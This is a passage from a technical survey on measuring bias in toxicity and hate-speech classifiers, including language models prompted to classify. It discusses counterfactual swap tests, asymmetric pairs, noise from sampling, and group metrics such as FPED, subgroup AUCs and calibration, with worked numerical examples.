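Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, do without the swapped copy. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and its gradient gives the rate at which a prediction would change if one of those numbers moved slightly. Their accumulated prediction sensitivity is

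P = wᵀ J v, with J(k, i) = |∂f_k(x) / ∂x_i|.

Here f_k is the probability of class k and x_i is one of the input numbers. The weights in w determine how much each class counts, and those in v determine how much each input counts. w and v each sum to one.

As a simplified example, suppose each word is represented by a single number, and the toxicity probability of "Some people are gay" has a slope of 0.8 for "gay" and 0.1 for each of the other three words. The harmless class has slopes of the same size because the two probabilities add up to one. If v puts all its weight on "gay", P is 0.8. If v weights the four words equally, P is 0.275, which is a poor measure of how much the prediction depends on the identity term.

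Krishna and colleagues, who studied only gender, chose v in two ways. One used a list of gendered words. The other trained a second classifier to predict gender from the text and gave more weight to the words it relied on, which included "social" and "architecture" as well as "she". They asked crowd workers whether predictions looked biased, using 900 texts, all of which a toxicity classifier had got wrong. The workers agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.47). A swap measure based on the work of Garg and colleagues correlated with their judgements at 0.21. Accumulated prediction sensitivity reached 0.23 with the word list and 0.36 with the second classifier, so most of the improvement seems to come from looking at more words, and little from replacing swaps with gradients.

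The method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most audits of commercial services. A gradient also describes only how the score changes near one input. Maughan and Near (2020), who proposed an earlier version of the measure in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, point out that sensitivity may be very low for one example and very high for a slightly modified one. Replacing "gay" with "straight" is a jump, so the slope at the original text doesn't determine the score after the swap. The slope can also be misleadingly small where the error is worst, because many classifiers produce their probability with a sigmoid curve, whose slope at probability p is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.02 at 0.98.

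Krishna and colleagues say that the absolute value of P is hard to interpret and recommend using P to compare models, but later evidence casts doubt on that use. Wang and colleagues tested 16 ways of estimating how much a hate speech classifier relies on identity words, including several based on gradients. Within a single model, the better ones were good at finding unfair predictions. For example, they ranked predictions by Qwen3-4B, a 2025 language model, on comments about race according to a gradient-based estimate of reliance. The half with the highest reliance had an average swap unfairness of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. But none of the 16 ranked different models as reliably as running the swap test on a small validation set. Wang and colleagues suggest that training methods meant to reduce bias also alter the gradients, making gradient-based estimates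 hard to compare between models.

### Pairs that deserve different labels

All these measures treat a change in prediction as a fault, which is right only if both texts should get the same label. "That's so gay" uses the word as an insult and "That's so straight" doesn't, so a classifier that gives them equal scores must be wrong about at least one. The same problem arises with stereotypes. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post stays hateful if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but with "women" it no longer makes sense as hate speech. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that names can be asymmetric too, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same sentiment score.

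Whether a change in prediction counts as an error sometimes depends on how toxicity is defined. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, consider "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" equally hateful. Garg and colleagues say that an attack on a particularly vulnerable group may deserve a different label, in which case requiring equal predictions could harm that group. A tester has to decide whether such pairs should receive the same label before interpreting the scores.

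Garg and colleagues expected fewer asymmetric pairs, in which the swap changes the correct label, among non-toxic comments. First, if a comment is toxic only because it attacks a vulnerable group, most swaps will make it harmless. Starting from a harmless comment, only the few swaps that introduce the vulnerable group will change the correct label. Second, people tend to write stereotypes about the group that the stereotype concerns. "That's so straight" would become toxic if "gay" replaced "straight", but few people write that sentence. Garg and colleagues therefore scored toxic and non-toxic comments separately and based their conclusions mainly on the non-toxic ones.

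Their results are consistent with this reasoning. On short real comments, the ordinary classifier had a gap of 0.241 for toxic comments and 0.140 for non-toxic ones. On template sentences, where the insult comes from an adjective and every pair is symmetric, the gap was smaller for toxic sentences (0.061) than for non-toxic ones (0.180). Asymmetric pairs could explain why the toxic gap is larger only on real comments, although the two sets of texts also differ in other ways.

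The heuristic fails when a harmless phrase has a hateful counterpart. A non-toxic comment that mentions "black power" is likely to become toxic when the swap produces "white power", a white supremacist slogan. A classifier that correctly scores the two comments differently gets a worse CTF gap than one that scores them the same. Garg and colleagues also doubt that the heuristic works for tasks such as sentiment analysis, where asymmetric pairs may not split as clearly by label.

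Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to filter out asymmetric pairs automatically. They kept a swapped copy only if GPT-2, a 2019 language model, gave it at least as high a probability as the original sentence. They expected a stereotype to become less likely when attached to the wrong group. To check this, they took 500 posts that GPT-2 scored as more likely with the original group than with any other, and asked annotators to guess the missing group from four options. The annotators, who also wrote the paper, were right 75% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When they chose the better of two swaps, their choice matched GPT-2's ranking only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

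The filter relies by design on stereotypes GPT-2 has learned, which could weaken a swap test. If GPT-2 associates Muslims with terrorism, it may assign a lower probability to "Muslim leaders condemned the terrorist attack" when any other group is substituted. The filter would then discard copies of a harmless sentence that a biased classifier might well misclassify. It also accepts bad copies. When Bauer and colleagues applied it to Dutch posts, it accepted "coming out as young" as a replacement for "coming out as female", along with copies that broke Dutch grammar.

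Asymmetric pairs can be kept if each text has a correct label, though this means someone has to label every copy. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses pairs in which one member is harmful and the other is not, and reports two figures: the share of pairs in which the prediction changes, and the share in which both predictions are correct. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of pairs in which the model gets both texts wrong. A classifier that correctly distinguishes "black power" from "white power" scores higher on the second figure.

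### What a gap of zero leaves open

A classifier that gives every text the same score has a CTF gap of zero but is useless. The blind classifier gives the same score, 0.61, to all four sentences whose identity terms were hidden from it. The gap between them is zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flags all four. The score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61, so the treatment became more equal because the classifier now wrongly flags that sentence too.

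A zero gap also applies only to the terms tested. On real non-toxic comments, the blind classifier's gap was 0.000 for the terms on its list and 0.090 for other identity terms, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's 0.091.

The result also doesn't necessarily extend to other sentences. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a sentiment classifier and picked out 34 test cases in which replacing a male word with its female counterpart changed the score by less than 0.005. They then generated 2.3 million variants of these sentences by replacing up to three other words, and repeated the swaps. On the variants, the classifier showed a noticeable bias for most of the word pairs. For "actor" and "actress", the two original sentences indicated a slight bias in one direction, but 141,780 variants indicated a bias in the other.

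Finally, the classifier may respond to a proxy, a feature that correlates with group membership without naming the group. Dialect is an important example. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate speech was more strongly correlated with markers of African-American English than with those of white-aligned English. Changing "Christians" to "Muslims" in a comment written in African-American English leaves the dialect the same. A classifier that penalizes the dialect will raise both versions' scores, and if it raises them equally, the CTF gap will be zero.

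## Swap tests on language models prompted to classify

A general-purpose language model can classify toxic comments without special training. Given an instruction, such as "Decide whether this comment is hateful", followed by the comment, it outputs a label. A tester can still swap the identity term and compare the two labels. But the labels also depend on the wording of the instruction and can differ from one run to the next, and sometimes the model outputs a refusal instead of a label.

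### Prompts, written scores and refusals

The result of a swap test applies to a model and a prompt together. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, had four models classify the same sentences with and without a definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition listed sex and national origin among the protected characteristics but left out immigration status. With the definition, one model, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught without it, and its written explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. A swap test on the same model would have found more bias against immigrants with the definition than without it.

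A prompt can also undermine a test by telling the model to do what the test is meant to observe. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, describe a protocol, not yet run on any model, for testing how language models treat different communities in Iraq. When they reviewed 25 groups of draft prompts, they found three with such instructions, for example to write "with the same depth and style". Their rules now forbid this.

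A trained classifier calculates its score inside the network, but testers often ask a chat model to write its score as text, such as "0.92". Wang and Song asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 with every label. GLM-5.3-Flash was usually less confident when it was wrong (its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.925), but MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors. A CTF gap calculated from written scores may therefore not be comparable between models, which is a reason to report label changes as well.

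A model may refuse to label a text "toxic" or "harmless". A tester who drops every pair containing a refusal could lose the clearest evidence, since a model that answers about Christians but refuses about Muslims is treating the two differently. Alseelawi and Aljumaily count refusal as a separate outcome. They set aside the pairs in which the model answered both versions or refused both, leaving those in which it refused only one. If the identity term made no difference, each version would be refused in about half of these pairs. McNemar's test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

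Detecting a difference in refusals between groups takes many pairs. If 15 of 50 pairs have one answer and one refusal, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a bias that puts 84% of those refusals on one group, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller bias. Studies have to report the response rate with the result, because a model that refuses every prompt shows no difference between groups.

### Separating a swap effect from chance

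Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At any temperature above zero, a model may label a borderline comment toxic on one run and harmless on the next, so a label that changes after a swap might have changed without the swap.

The basic check is to run the original text several times and see how often its label changes with no swap at all. It is better to repeat the swapped copy as well. Suppose the model labels the original toxic with probability p and the copy with probability q. One run of each will disagree with probability

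p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the copy with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two figures from the first leaves

(p − q)²,

which is zero only if the swap makes no difference. If p and q are both 0.9, the label changes in 18% of swaps, and all of that is chance. If q is 0.6 instead, the label changes in 42% of swaps, compared with an average of 33% for repeats, and the difference of 9 points is 0.3².

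Repeating only the original can hide a large effect. If p is 0.5 and q is 1, two runs on the original disagree half the time, and so do a run on the original and a run on its copy, so the comparison shows no effect. The same subtraction works for numerical scores, with squared differences in place of disagreements, and the result is the squared difference between the two average scores.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, though models run on a provider's servers can still vary a little. It doesn't help when a comment is so close to the borderline that any rewording would change its label. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" in the same comments gives a rough idea of how often that happens. The direction of the changes is also informative, because chance alone should not consistently disadvantage the same group.

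Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to run every prompt three times, take the majority outcome, and then repeat the whole experiment. They will accept an effect only if it is statistically significant both times. Few published swap tests of language models are this careful, so several of the high failure rates below are hard to interpret.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing lets software engineers test a program without knowing the correct output, by checking a relation that should hold between two outputs. For example, a sorting program should return the same result when its input list is reversed, so a difference reveals a bug. A swap test is a metamorphic test that checks whether the label stays the same when identity terms are swapped.

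Two frameworks from 2025, GenFair and CAFFE, apply swap tests to language models. Both compare free-text answers rather than labels, so their failure rates are not flip rates.

Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), in *GenFair*, started from 15 templates and varied attributes such as religion, occupation and income to produce 37,000 prompts, of which they used 7,000. They then altered each prompt according to one of eight relations. Some remove an attribute, some replace it, and one only reorders the attributes. The answer is supposed to keep the same tone after any of these changes. A separate classifier assigned each answer an emotion, such as happy, sad or angry, and they counted a change of emotion as a fault.

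GenFair found faults in 73% of pairs for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3, compared with 54% and 51% for plain templates. Srinivasan and Abdel take the higher rate as a sign of better detection, but some of their pairs should get different answers. One example changes a nurse who "is recognized" for patient care into one who "is not recognized". Another changes a female beginner engineer into a male senior one, who presumably needs different career advice. They also collected only one answer per prompt, and they give the temperature as 0.7 in one place and zero in another, so readers can't tell how often the tone would have changed if the same prompt were rerun.

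*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* introduces CAFFE, in which each test case records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings, and how similar the two answers must be to pass. This is useful because all of these can affect the result. The scoring is much weaker, because the developers tried three similarity measures on the same answers and adopted the one that found the most failures. For GPT-4o mini, the choice of measure changed the apparent amount of bias about twelvefold. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, 75% of answer pairs failed under the chosen measure, while a measure based on BERT never failed more than 6.3%.

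CAFFE also has a set of "toxicity detection" prompts, and it marked 98.6% of the pairs as failures for GPT-4o mini, 97.9% for Mistral-7B and 93.8% for Llama-2-7B. An earlier metamorphic framework, METAL, had reported about 32% for the same Llama model. Two answers that both call a comment toxic will fail CAFFE's test if their wording differs enough, so these figures do not mean that the models changed their verdict on nearly every comment. Two answers to an identical prompt might also fail, but CAFFE did not check this. One of its example pairs asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and then of straight men, and good answers to those two questions would differ. The paper accepts that not every difference is a fault and leaves the final judgement to a human tester.

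### FairToT and its second pass

*When to Invoke* presents FairToT, a method that looks for unequal scores while the model is in use and then asks the model to correct them. It works with written toxicity scores. For each sentence, FairToT obtains one score with a placeholder where the group's name would be and one score with each group filled in. Let d(n, e) be the score of sentence n with group e, minus the score of sentence n with the placeholder. The two indicators are:

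- Sentence Fairness Variance (SFV) is the variance of d(n, e) across groups, averaged over sentences.
- Entity Fairness Dispersion (EFD) is the variance of d(n, e) across sentences, averaged over groups.

In one example, a sentence scored 0.92 with "Blacks", 0.95 with "Jews", 0.93 with "Muslims" and 0.01 with "White people", a variance of 0.16. EFD is a strange measure of bias, because a model that added 0.3 to the score of every sentence about Muslims would be consistent and so have an EFD of zero, whereas SFV would detect the difference.

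FairToT sends a sentence for a second pass if its combined risk reaches 0.35:

risk = ½ × (variance for this sentence / 0.25) + ½ × (dispersion across groups).

In the worked example, the second term comes from a different formula and equals 0.43 on its own. Any sentence would therefore exceed the threshold, as all five do, so the example does not show the method selecting anything.

The second prompt contains all versions of the sentence and a statement that they differ only in the group they mention. Its instructions are to give probabilities within 0.02 of each other and to offset the scores by −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in repeating order. For four groups, those offsets have a variance of 0.000069.

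The reported results show that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B can follow an instruction to write nearly equal numbers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on Latent Hatred, a set of tweets from US extremist accounts, SFV fell from 0.112–0.120 to 0.00007–0.00011. In the worked example, it fell to 0.000069 for every sentence. Reductions were similar with Llama-3.1-8B and on two other datasets, one of offensive tweets and one drawn from ToxiGen.

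This doesn't show that the model's scores are accurate. The paper doesn't report accuracy, and a model that answered 0.5 every time would have done even better on SFV. All the test texts were hateful, and nobody checked whether the second pass raises the scores of harmless comments.

In a side experiment, making Llama-3.1-8B's output more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 increased its SFV on the offensive tweets about a hundredfold, from 0.00006 to 0.0065.

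### Small models with retrieval

Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up related documents and adds them to the model's prompt. An identity term can then affect the result by changing both which documents the system finds and how the model processes the text.

Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three small models on sentiment classification. They took 100 texts with no demographic cue and added each of 21 cues about race, gender, sexual orientation or age, which gave 2,100 pairs. The test therefore added identity terms rather than swapping them. For every text, the system retrieved four comments from a collection of about 140,000 based on Civil Comments.

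| Model | Pairs in which the sentiment label changed |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 377 (18.0%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 634 (30.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 693 (33.0%) |

The number of toxic comments among the four retrieved changed in 599 pairs (28.5%). Cues about race accounted for 47% of those changes and cues about sexual orientation for 29%, although the paper does not adjust these shares for how many of the 21 cues were in each category.

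Oliveira and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main source of the unfairness, but their experiment can't show this because they never ran the models without retrieval. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.1 without rerunning the original texts, so they can't tell how many labels would change by chance. Adding a phrase unrelated to identity might also change some labels. The 18% to 33% range therefore mixes the effect of identity with other causes, in unknown proportions.

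### Do recent models still change their labels?

Language models prompted to classify do change their labels when the identity term is swapped, but only for a small share of sentences, and that share varies a lot between models. The best evidence is Wang and Song's test from September 2026. They used the 421 HateCheck templates that are identical for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless, and set the temperature to zero. They measured extra misses as the rate at which a model missed hateful sentences about women minus its average rate for the other six groups on the same templates.

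| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates with a label change | Extra misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | No clear difference |

The least accurate model changed its labels least, so accuracy did not predict how stable a model's labels were here. The third column gives the share of templates whose seven versions did not all get the same label. When one version differs, six of the 21 possible pairs flip, meaning that the two versions get different labels. When the versions split three to four, 12 pairs flip. Hy4's 10.5% therefore corresponds to a flip rate of between 3% and 6%.

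Wang and Song report no repeated runs, so some of these changes could be noise, but noise would not concentrate on women. Röttger and colleagues had reported the same weakness in BERT-based classifiers.

The models' explanations suggest that they miss hate speech against women because they read it as personal dislike. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its explanations showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. The definition that caused problems for immigrants did little to narrow the gap for women, even though it named sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant.

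The models' reading of some sentences is partly defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat against the first is weaker evidence of group hatred. The correct label may therefore differ within some of these pairs. This reasoning doesn't cover "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also failed to label as hate speech. It also fits badly with the fact that all four models labelled "You are human garbage" as hate speech, although the sentence mentions no group.

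When Wang and Song compared identical templates, most differences between groups on harmless sentences disappeared. One exception was GLM, which wrongly flagged sentences about black people 3.6 percentage points more often than the same sentences about others (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). Older commercial services did worse. Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms in their 2024 audit and found that most minority terms raised the scores of harmless texts. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

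*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) suggests that the old problem with the word "gay" also persists. On machine-written texts about gay people, Perspective API flagged 87 correctly and 508 wrongly. The study counted errors without testing swapped copies, so it can't show that the word itself caused them, and the problem did not appear in the original benchmark's results.

A result for one model is weak evidence about another. Wang and Song tested four models, all from Chinese developers, and left Western models to later work. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems on identical content about 125 groups and found systematic differences in their thresholds for flagging it. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service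 treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

Letting a model write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers is not a reliable fix. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tested three reasoning models on tables of personal data such as credit records. Reasoning removed some label changes and created others, because it pushed the model further towards the label it already favoured for each version of a pair. The tasks did not include toxicity detection, and Wang and Song left reasoning at each provider's default setting, so the effect of reasoning on hate speech labels is still unknown.

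## Measuring fairness across groups

A group comparison uses different texts for each group instead of swapped copies of the same text, so it avoids the bad grammar and leftover cues that swapping can produce. But the tester has to know which group each text mentions and, for most metrics, whether the text is really toxic.

"Group" again means the group that the text mentions, which may not be the writer's own. Dixon and colleagues defined bias this way because information about writers and readers is often unavailable.

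### Parity, opportunity and odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) compares three standards of fairness. Let Y be the correct label and Ŷ the predicted label, each 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, and let A be the group.

- Demographic parity requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) to be the same for every group a, so the classifier flags an equal share of the comments about each group.
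- Equalized odds requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) to be the same for every group, for both y = 0 and y = 1. That means equal FPR and equal TPR.
- Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1, which is equal TPR.

Demographic parity ignores the correct labels, which makes it a poor standard for toxicity detection. In Civil Comments, 28.4% of comments about homosexual people are toxic, compared with 13.7% of comments about women, so a perfect classifier would miss demographic parity by almost 15 percentage points. Researchers still use it; *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), for example, applies it to 56 language models, with 1,000 comments that mention black people and 1,000 that mention white people. That use is reasonable only if the two sets contain the same share of toxic comments.

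"Equal opportunity" is also confusing because it can refer to different errors in papers on toxicity, so readers have to check which one is meant. Hardt and colleagues had decisions like lending in mind, where Y = 1 is the good outcome (the borrower repays). In moderation, Y = 1 means that the comment is toxic, and the writers who deserve protection are those with Y = 0. That is presumably why *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) compares FPRs under the name of equal opportunity. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original formula and compares TPRs.

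### Gaps and equality differences

For two groups g and h, the simplest measures are the pairwise gaps:

FPR gap = |FPR_g − FPR_h| and TPR gap = |TPR_g − TPR_h|.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of groups, so Dixon and colleagues compared each group with the overall rate instead. The false positive equality difference (FPED) and true positive equality difference (TPED) are

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_g| and TPED = Σ |TPR − TPR_g|, summed over the groups g.

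Dixon and colleagues used the false negative rate instead of the TPR that TPED uses. The result is the same because the two rates add up to one. Pruksachatkun and colleagues add FPED and TPED to get a single score for equalized odds.

Suppose a classifier's overall FPR is 0.10 and its FPRs for three groups are 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. Then

FPED = 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.19.

Most of this total comes from one group, but three groups each 0.063 above the overall rate would give the same total. The sum also grows with the number of groups. A fourth group with an FPR of 0.12 would raise FPED to 0.21, even though that rate is close to the overall one. Czarnowska and colleagues argue that a metric should not depend on the number of groups and recommend dividing by it. Without this division, FPEDs from papers that use different lists of groups aren't comparable.

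Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and sorted the metrics by what they compare:

| Comparison | What it measures | Example | Value for the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | How far apart two groups are on average | Mean FPR gap over all pairs | 0.113 |
| Background | How far a group is from a reference rate | FPED divided by the number of groups | 0.063 |
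| Multi-group | Whether the group makes any difference | Highest FPR minus lowest | 0.170 |

A background comparison can use the whole dataset or a privileged group as its reference. The CTF gap is also a background comparison, with the original text as its reference.

The choice of error rate often matters more than the choice of comparison. In one of Czarnowska and colleagues' tests, a sentiment classifier's false negative rate was very different for sentences about cisgender people than for other sentences, but FPED showed no difference. They suggest deciding which error does more harm in the intended use and measuring that one. They also warn that ratios can make small differences look large. If one group has an FPR of 0.002 and another 0.001, the ratio is 2, although the classifier wrongly flags only one more harmless comment per thousand in the first group.

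A classifier that flags nothing, or flags everything, has the same FPR and TPR for every group, so its FPED and TPED are both a perfect zero. Poor classifiers can also have zero gaps in practice. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) tried to remove information about religion from the internal representations of a trained toxicity classifier. The classifier's FPR, TPR and AUC gaps for religion all fell to zero, but its AUC was 0.523, barely better than guessing, so they advise against the method.

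Less extreme faults can also affect all groups equally. Wang and Song found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash misclassified 27 of the 173 HateCheck cases that quote hate speech in order to object to it. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so comparing error rates between groups would not reveal them.

### Ranking scores

FPR and TPR gaps also depend on the threshold. Here are invented scores for eleven comments. Five mention a particular group, and the other six are the background:

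| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Group | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches every toxic comment, but it also flags two of the three harmless comments about the group and none of the harmless background comments. The FPR gap is 0.67 and the TPR gap is zero. Raising the threshold to 0.78 eliminates the false positives. The classifier still catches both toxic comments about the group but only one of the three from the background, so the FPR gap falls to zero and the TPR gap rises to 0.67. A paper could report either result for the same scores. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal, but a site may well choose another.

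Borkan and colleagues avoid the choice by using AUC, the probability that a harmless comment scores lower than a toxic one. They calculate it three times for each group, with different comments:

- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and toxic comments about the group. All six pairs above are in the right order, so it is 1.0.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments about the group with toxic background comments. The harmless comment at 0.65 outranks one toxic comment and the one at 0.75 outranks two. Six of nine pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.67.
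- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments about the group with harmless background comments. All six pairs are in order, so it is 1.0.

A low BPSN AUC points to false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC points to false negatives. In the example, the classifier perfectly separates harmless from toxic comments within the group but scores the whole group too high, so no single threshold can classify both the group and the background correctly.

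The first version of Perspective API showed a similar pattern. On Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, its subgroup AUC was 0.98 for both "gay" and "homosexual", but its BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual". A BPSN AUC below 0.5 means that a harmless sentence with the word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. In the later version, the BPSN AUC was 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual".

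The first version looked much better on an older metric, pinned AUC, scoring 0.87 for "gay" and 0.85 for "homosexual". Dixon and colleagues had defined pinned AUC as the AUC on a mixture of comments, half about the group and half from the whole dataset. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that it is a weighted average of four AUCs, the three above and the AUC of the background alone. If half the comments in each part are toxic, each of the four gets a weight of 25%, so pinned AUC can be high even when one of them is low.

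The weights also change with the share of toxic comments. When Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the test set, the pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, even though the classifier hadn't changed. By their formula, the deletion cut the weight of the BPSN pairs from 25% to about 17%. In real data the toxic share differs from group to group, so pinned AUC could rank the groups wrongly. The three separate AUCs don't have this problem, because each takes its harmless comments from one source and its toxic comments from one source.

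AUC does miss shifts that are too small to put a harmless comment above a toxic one. For these, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label:

AEG = ½ − P(a background comment scores higher than a comment about the group).

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means neither set tends to score higher. In the example, it is 0.5 for harmless comments and 0.33 for toxic ones. But it measures how consistently the group's comments score higher, not how much higher. If the group's harmless comments had scored 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, the gap for harmless comments would still be 0.5. Borkan and colleagues also simulated a classifier whose scores for one group varied more widely around the same average. None of their five metrics showed a notable difference.

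With several AUCs for each group, someone usually wants a single number. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, describe most ways of getting one as a generalized mean,

M_p = ((1/n) Σ v_i^p)^(1/p),

where v_i is the score of group i. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls the worst groups count for more. Jigsaw's Kaggle competition on unintended bias used p = −5. For groups with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.83 and the competition's formula gives 0.72.

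### Calibration within a group

A site that sends comments to moderators when the score exceeds 0.8 may assume that about the same share of them will be toxic whichever group they mention. Expected calibration error (ECE) tests this. The tester sorts a group's comments into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its comments that are toxic:

ECE_g = Σ (n_b / n) |t_b − s_b|, summed over the bins b.

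Here n_b is the number of the group's comments in bin b, n is the group's total, t_b is the share of the bin's comments that are toxic, and s_b is the bin's average score. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.1 to 80 comments about a group, and 8 of them are toxic. It gives a score of 0.8 to another 20 comments, and 10 of them are toxic. The average score matches the toxic share in the first bin and is off by 0.3 in the second, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

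*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* applies this to Civil Comments, using 15 bins. A classifier with ordinary training had a very good overall ECE of 0.013. The ECE was 0.010 for comments that mentioned no group, but 0.039 for comments about women, 0.087 for white people, 0.096 for gay and lesbian people and 0.144 for Jewish people. These higher values have little effect on the overall figure because 18,217 of the 20,000 test comments mentioned no group.

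The last figure, 0.144, is uncertain because only 83 test comments were about Jewish people. If their scores were spread evenly over the 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.14 on average, because outcomes in such small bins rarely match the predicted probabilities. The real scores cluster near zero, which reduces the error from chance, but chance probably still accounts for some of the 0.144.

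A classifier can be well calibrated in every group without satisfying equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof that the two generally conflict, and the toxic shares in Civil Comments show why. In that dataset, 28.4% of comments about homosexual people are toxic, compared with 13.7% of comments about women. A classifier that gives only the scores 0.1 and 0.8, and is perfectly calibrated for every group, would have to give the higher score to 26% of comments about homosexual people and 5% of comments about women. In both groups, one in five comments scored 0.8 would be harmless, so a threshold of 0.5 would produce an FPR of 7.3% for comments about homosexual people and 1.2% for comments about women.

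### The effect of the test set

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* points out that the test data for measuring equal opportunity can be sampled or generated in many ways. Elsafoury and colleagues measured how much this choice can matter. They trained three language models (ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa) on Jigsaw's comments and calculated FPR, TPR and AUC gaps for gender, race and religion. In their original test set, the groups differed in the number of comments and the share that were toxic. They then built a balanced set of 55,476 comments by swapping identity words, so that comments about white or Asian people, for example, also appeared as comments about black people.

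The classifiers stayed the same, but 19 of the 27 gaps shrank. Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that fairness scores improve on balanced data. The other eight gaps grew, and the changes in TPR gaps went in opposite directions for gender and religion:

| TPR gap | Original test set | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, ALBERT | 0.081 | 0.038 |
| Gender, BERT | 0.111 | 0.036 |
| Gender, RoBERTa | 0.084 | 0.031 |
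| Religion, ALBERT | 0.060 | 0.108 |
| Religion, BERT | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Religion, RoBERTa | 0.030 | 0.160 |

On the original set, a gap reflects both the classifier's reaction to identity words and differences in what people write about each group. Balancing removes most of the effect of those differences, which can make the gap smaller or larger. But the swapped copies in the balanced set keep the original label, which is wrong for asymmetric pairs, so a classifier that correctly passes a harmless copy can be scored as missing a toxic comment. This could explain part of the increase for religion.

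Even a carefully designed test set can produce a gap of this kind. Across all of HateCheck, Wang and Song found that GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about black people contained slurs that black speakers have reclaimed. The model does have a problem with reclaimed slurs, but the comparison isn't fair, because HateCheck doesn't include these cases, which are the hardest, for most other groups.

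### Small groups and chance

The FPR for a group depends only on the harmless comments about that group, and there may not be many. If a test set has 70 such comments and the classifier flags 10, the FPR is 14%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

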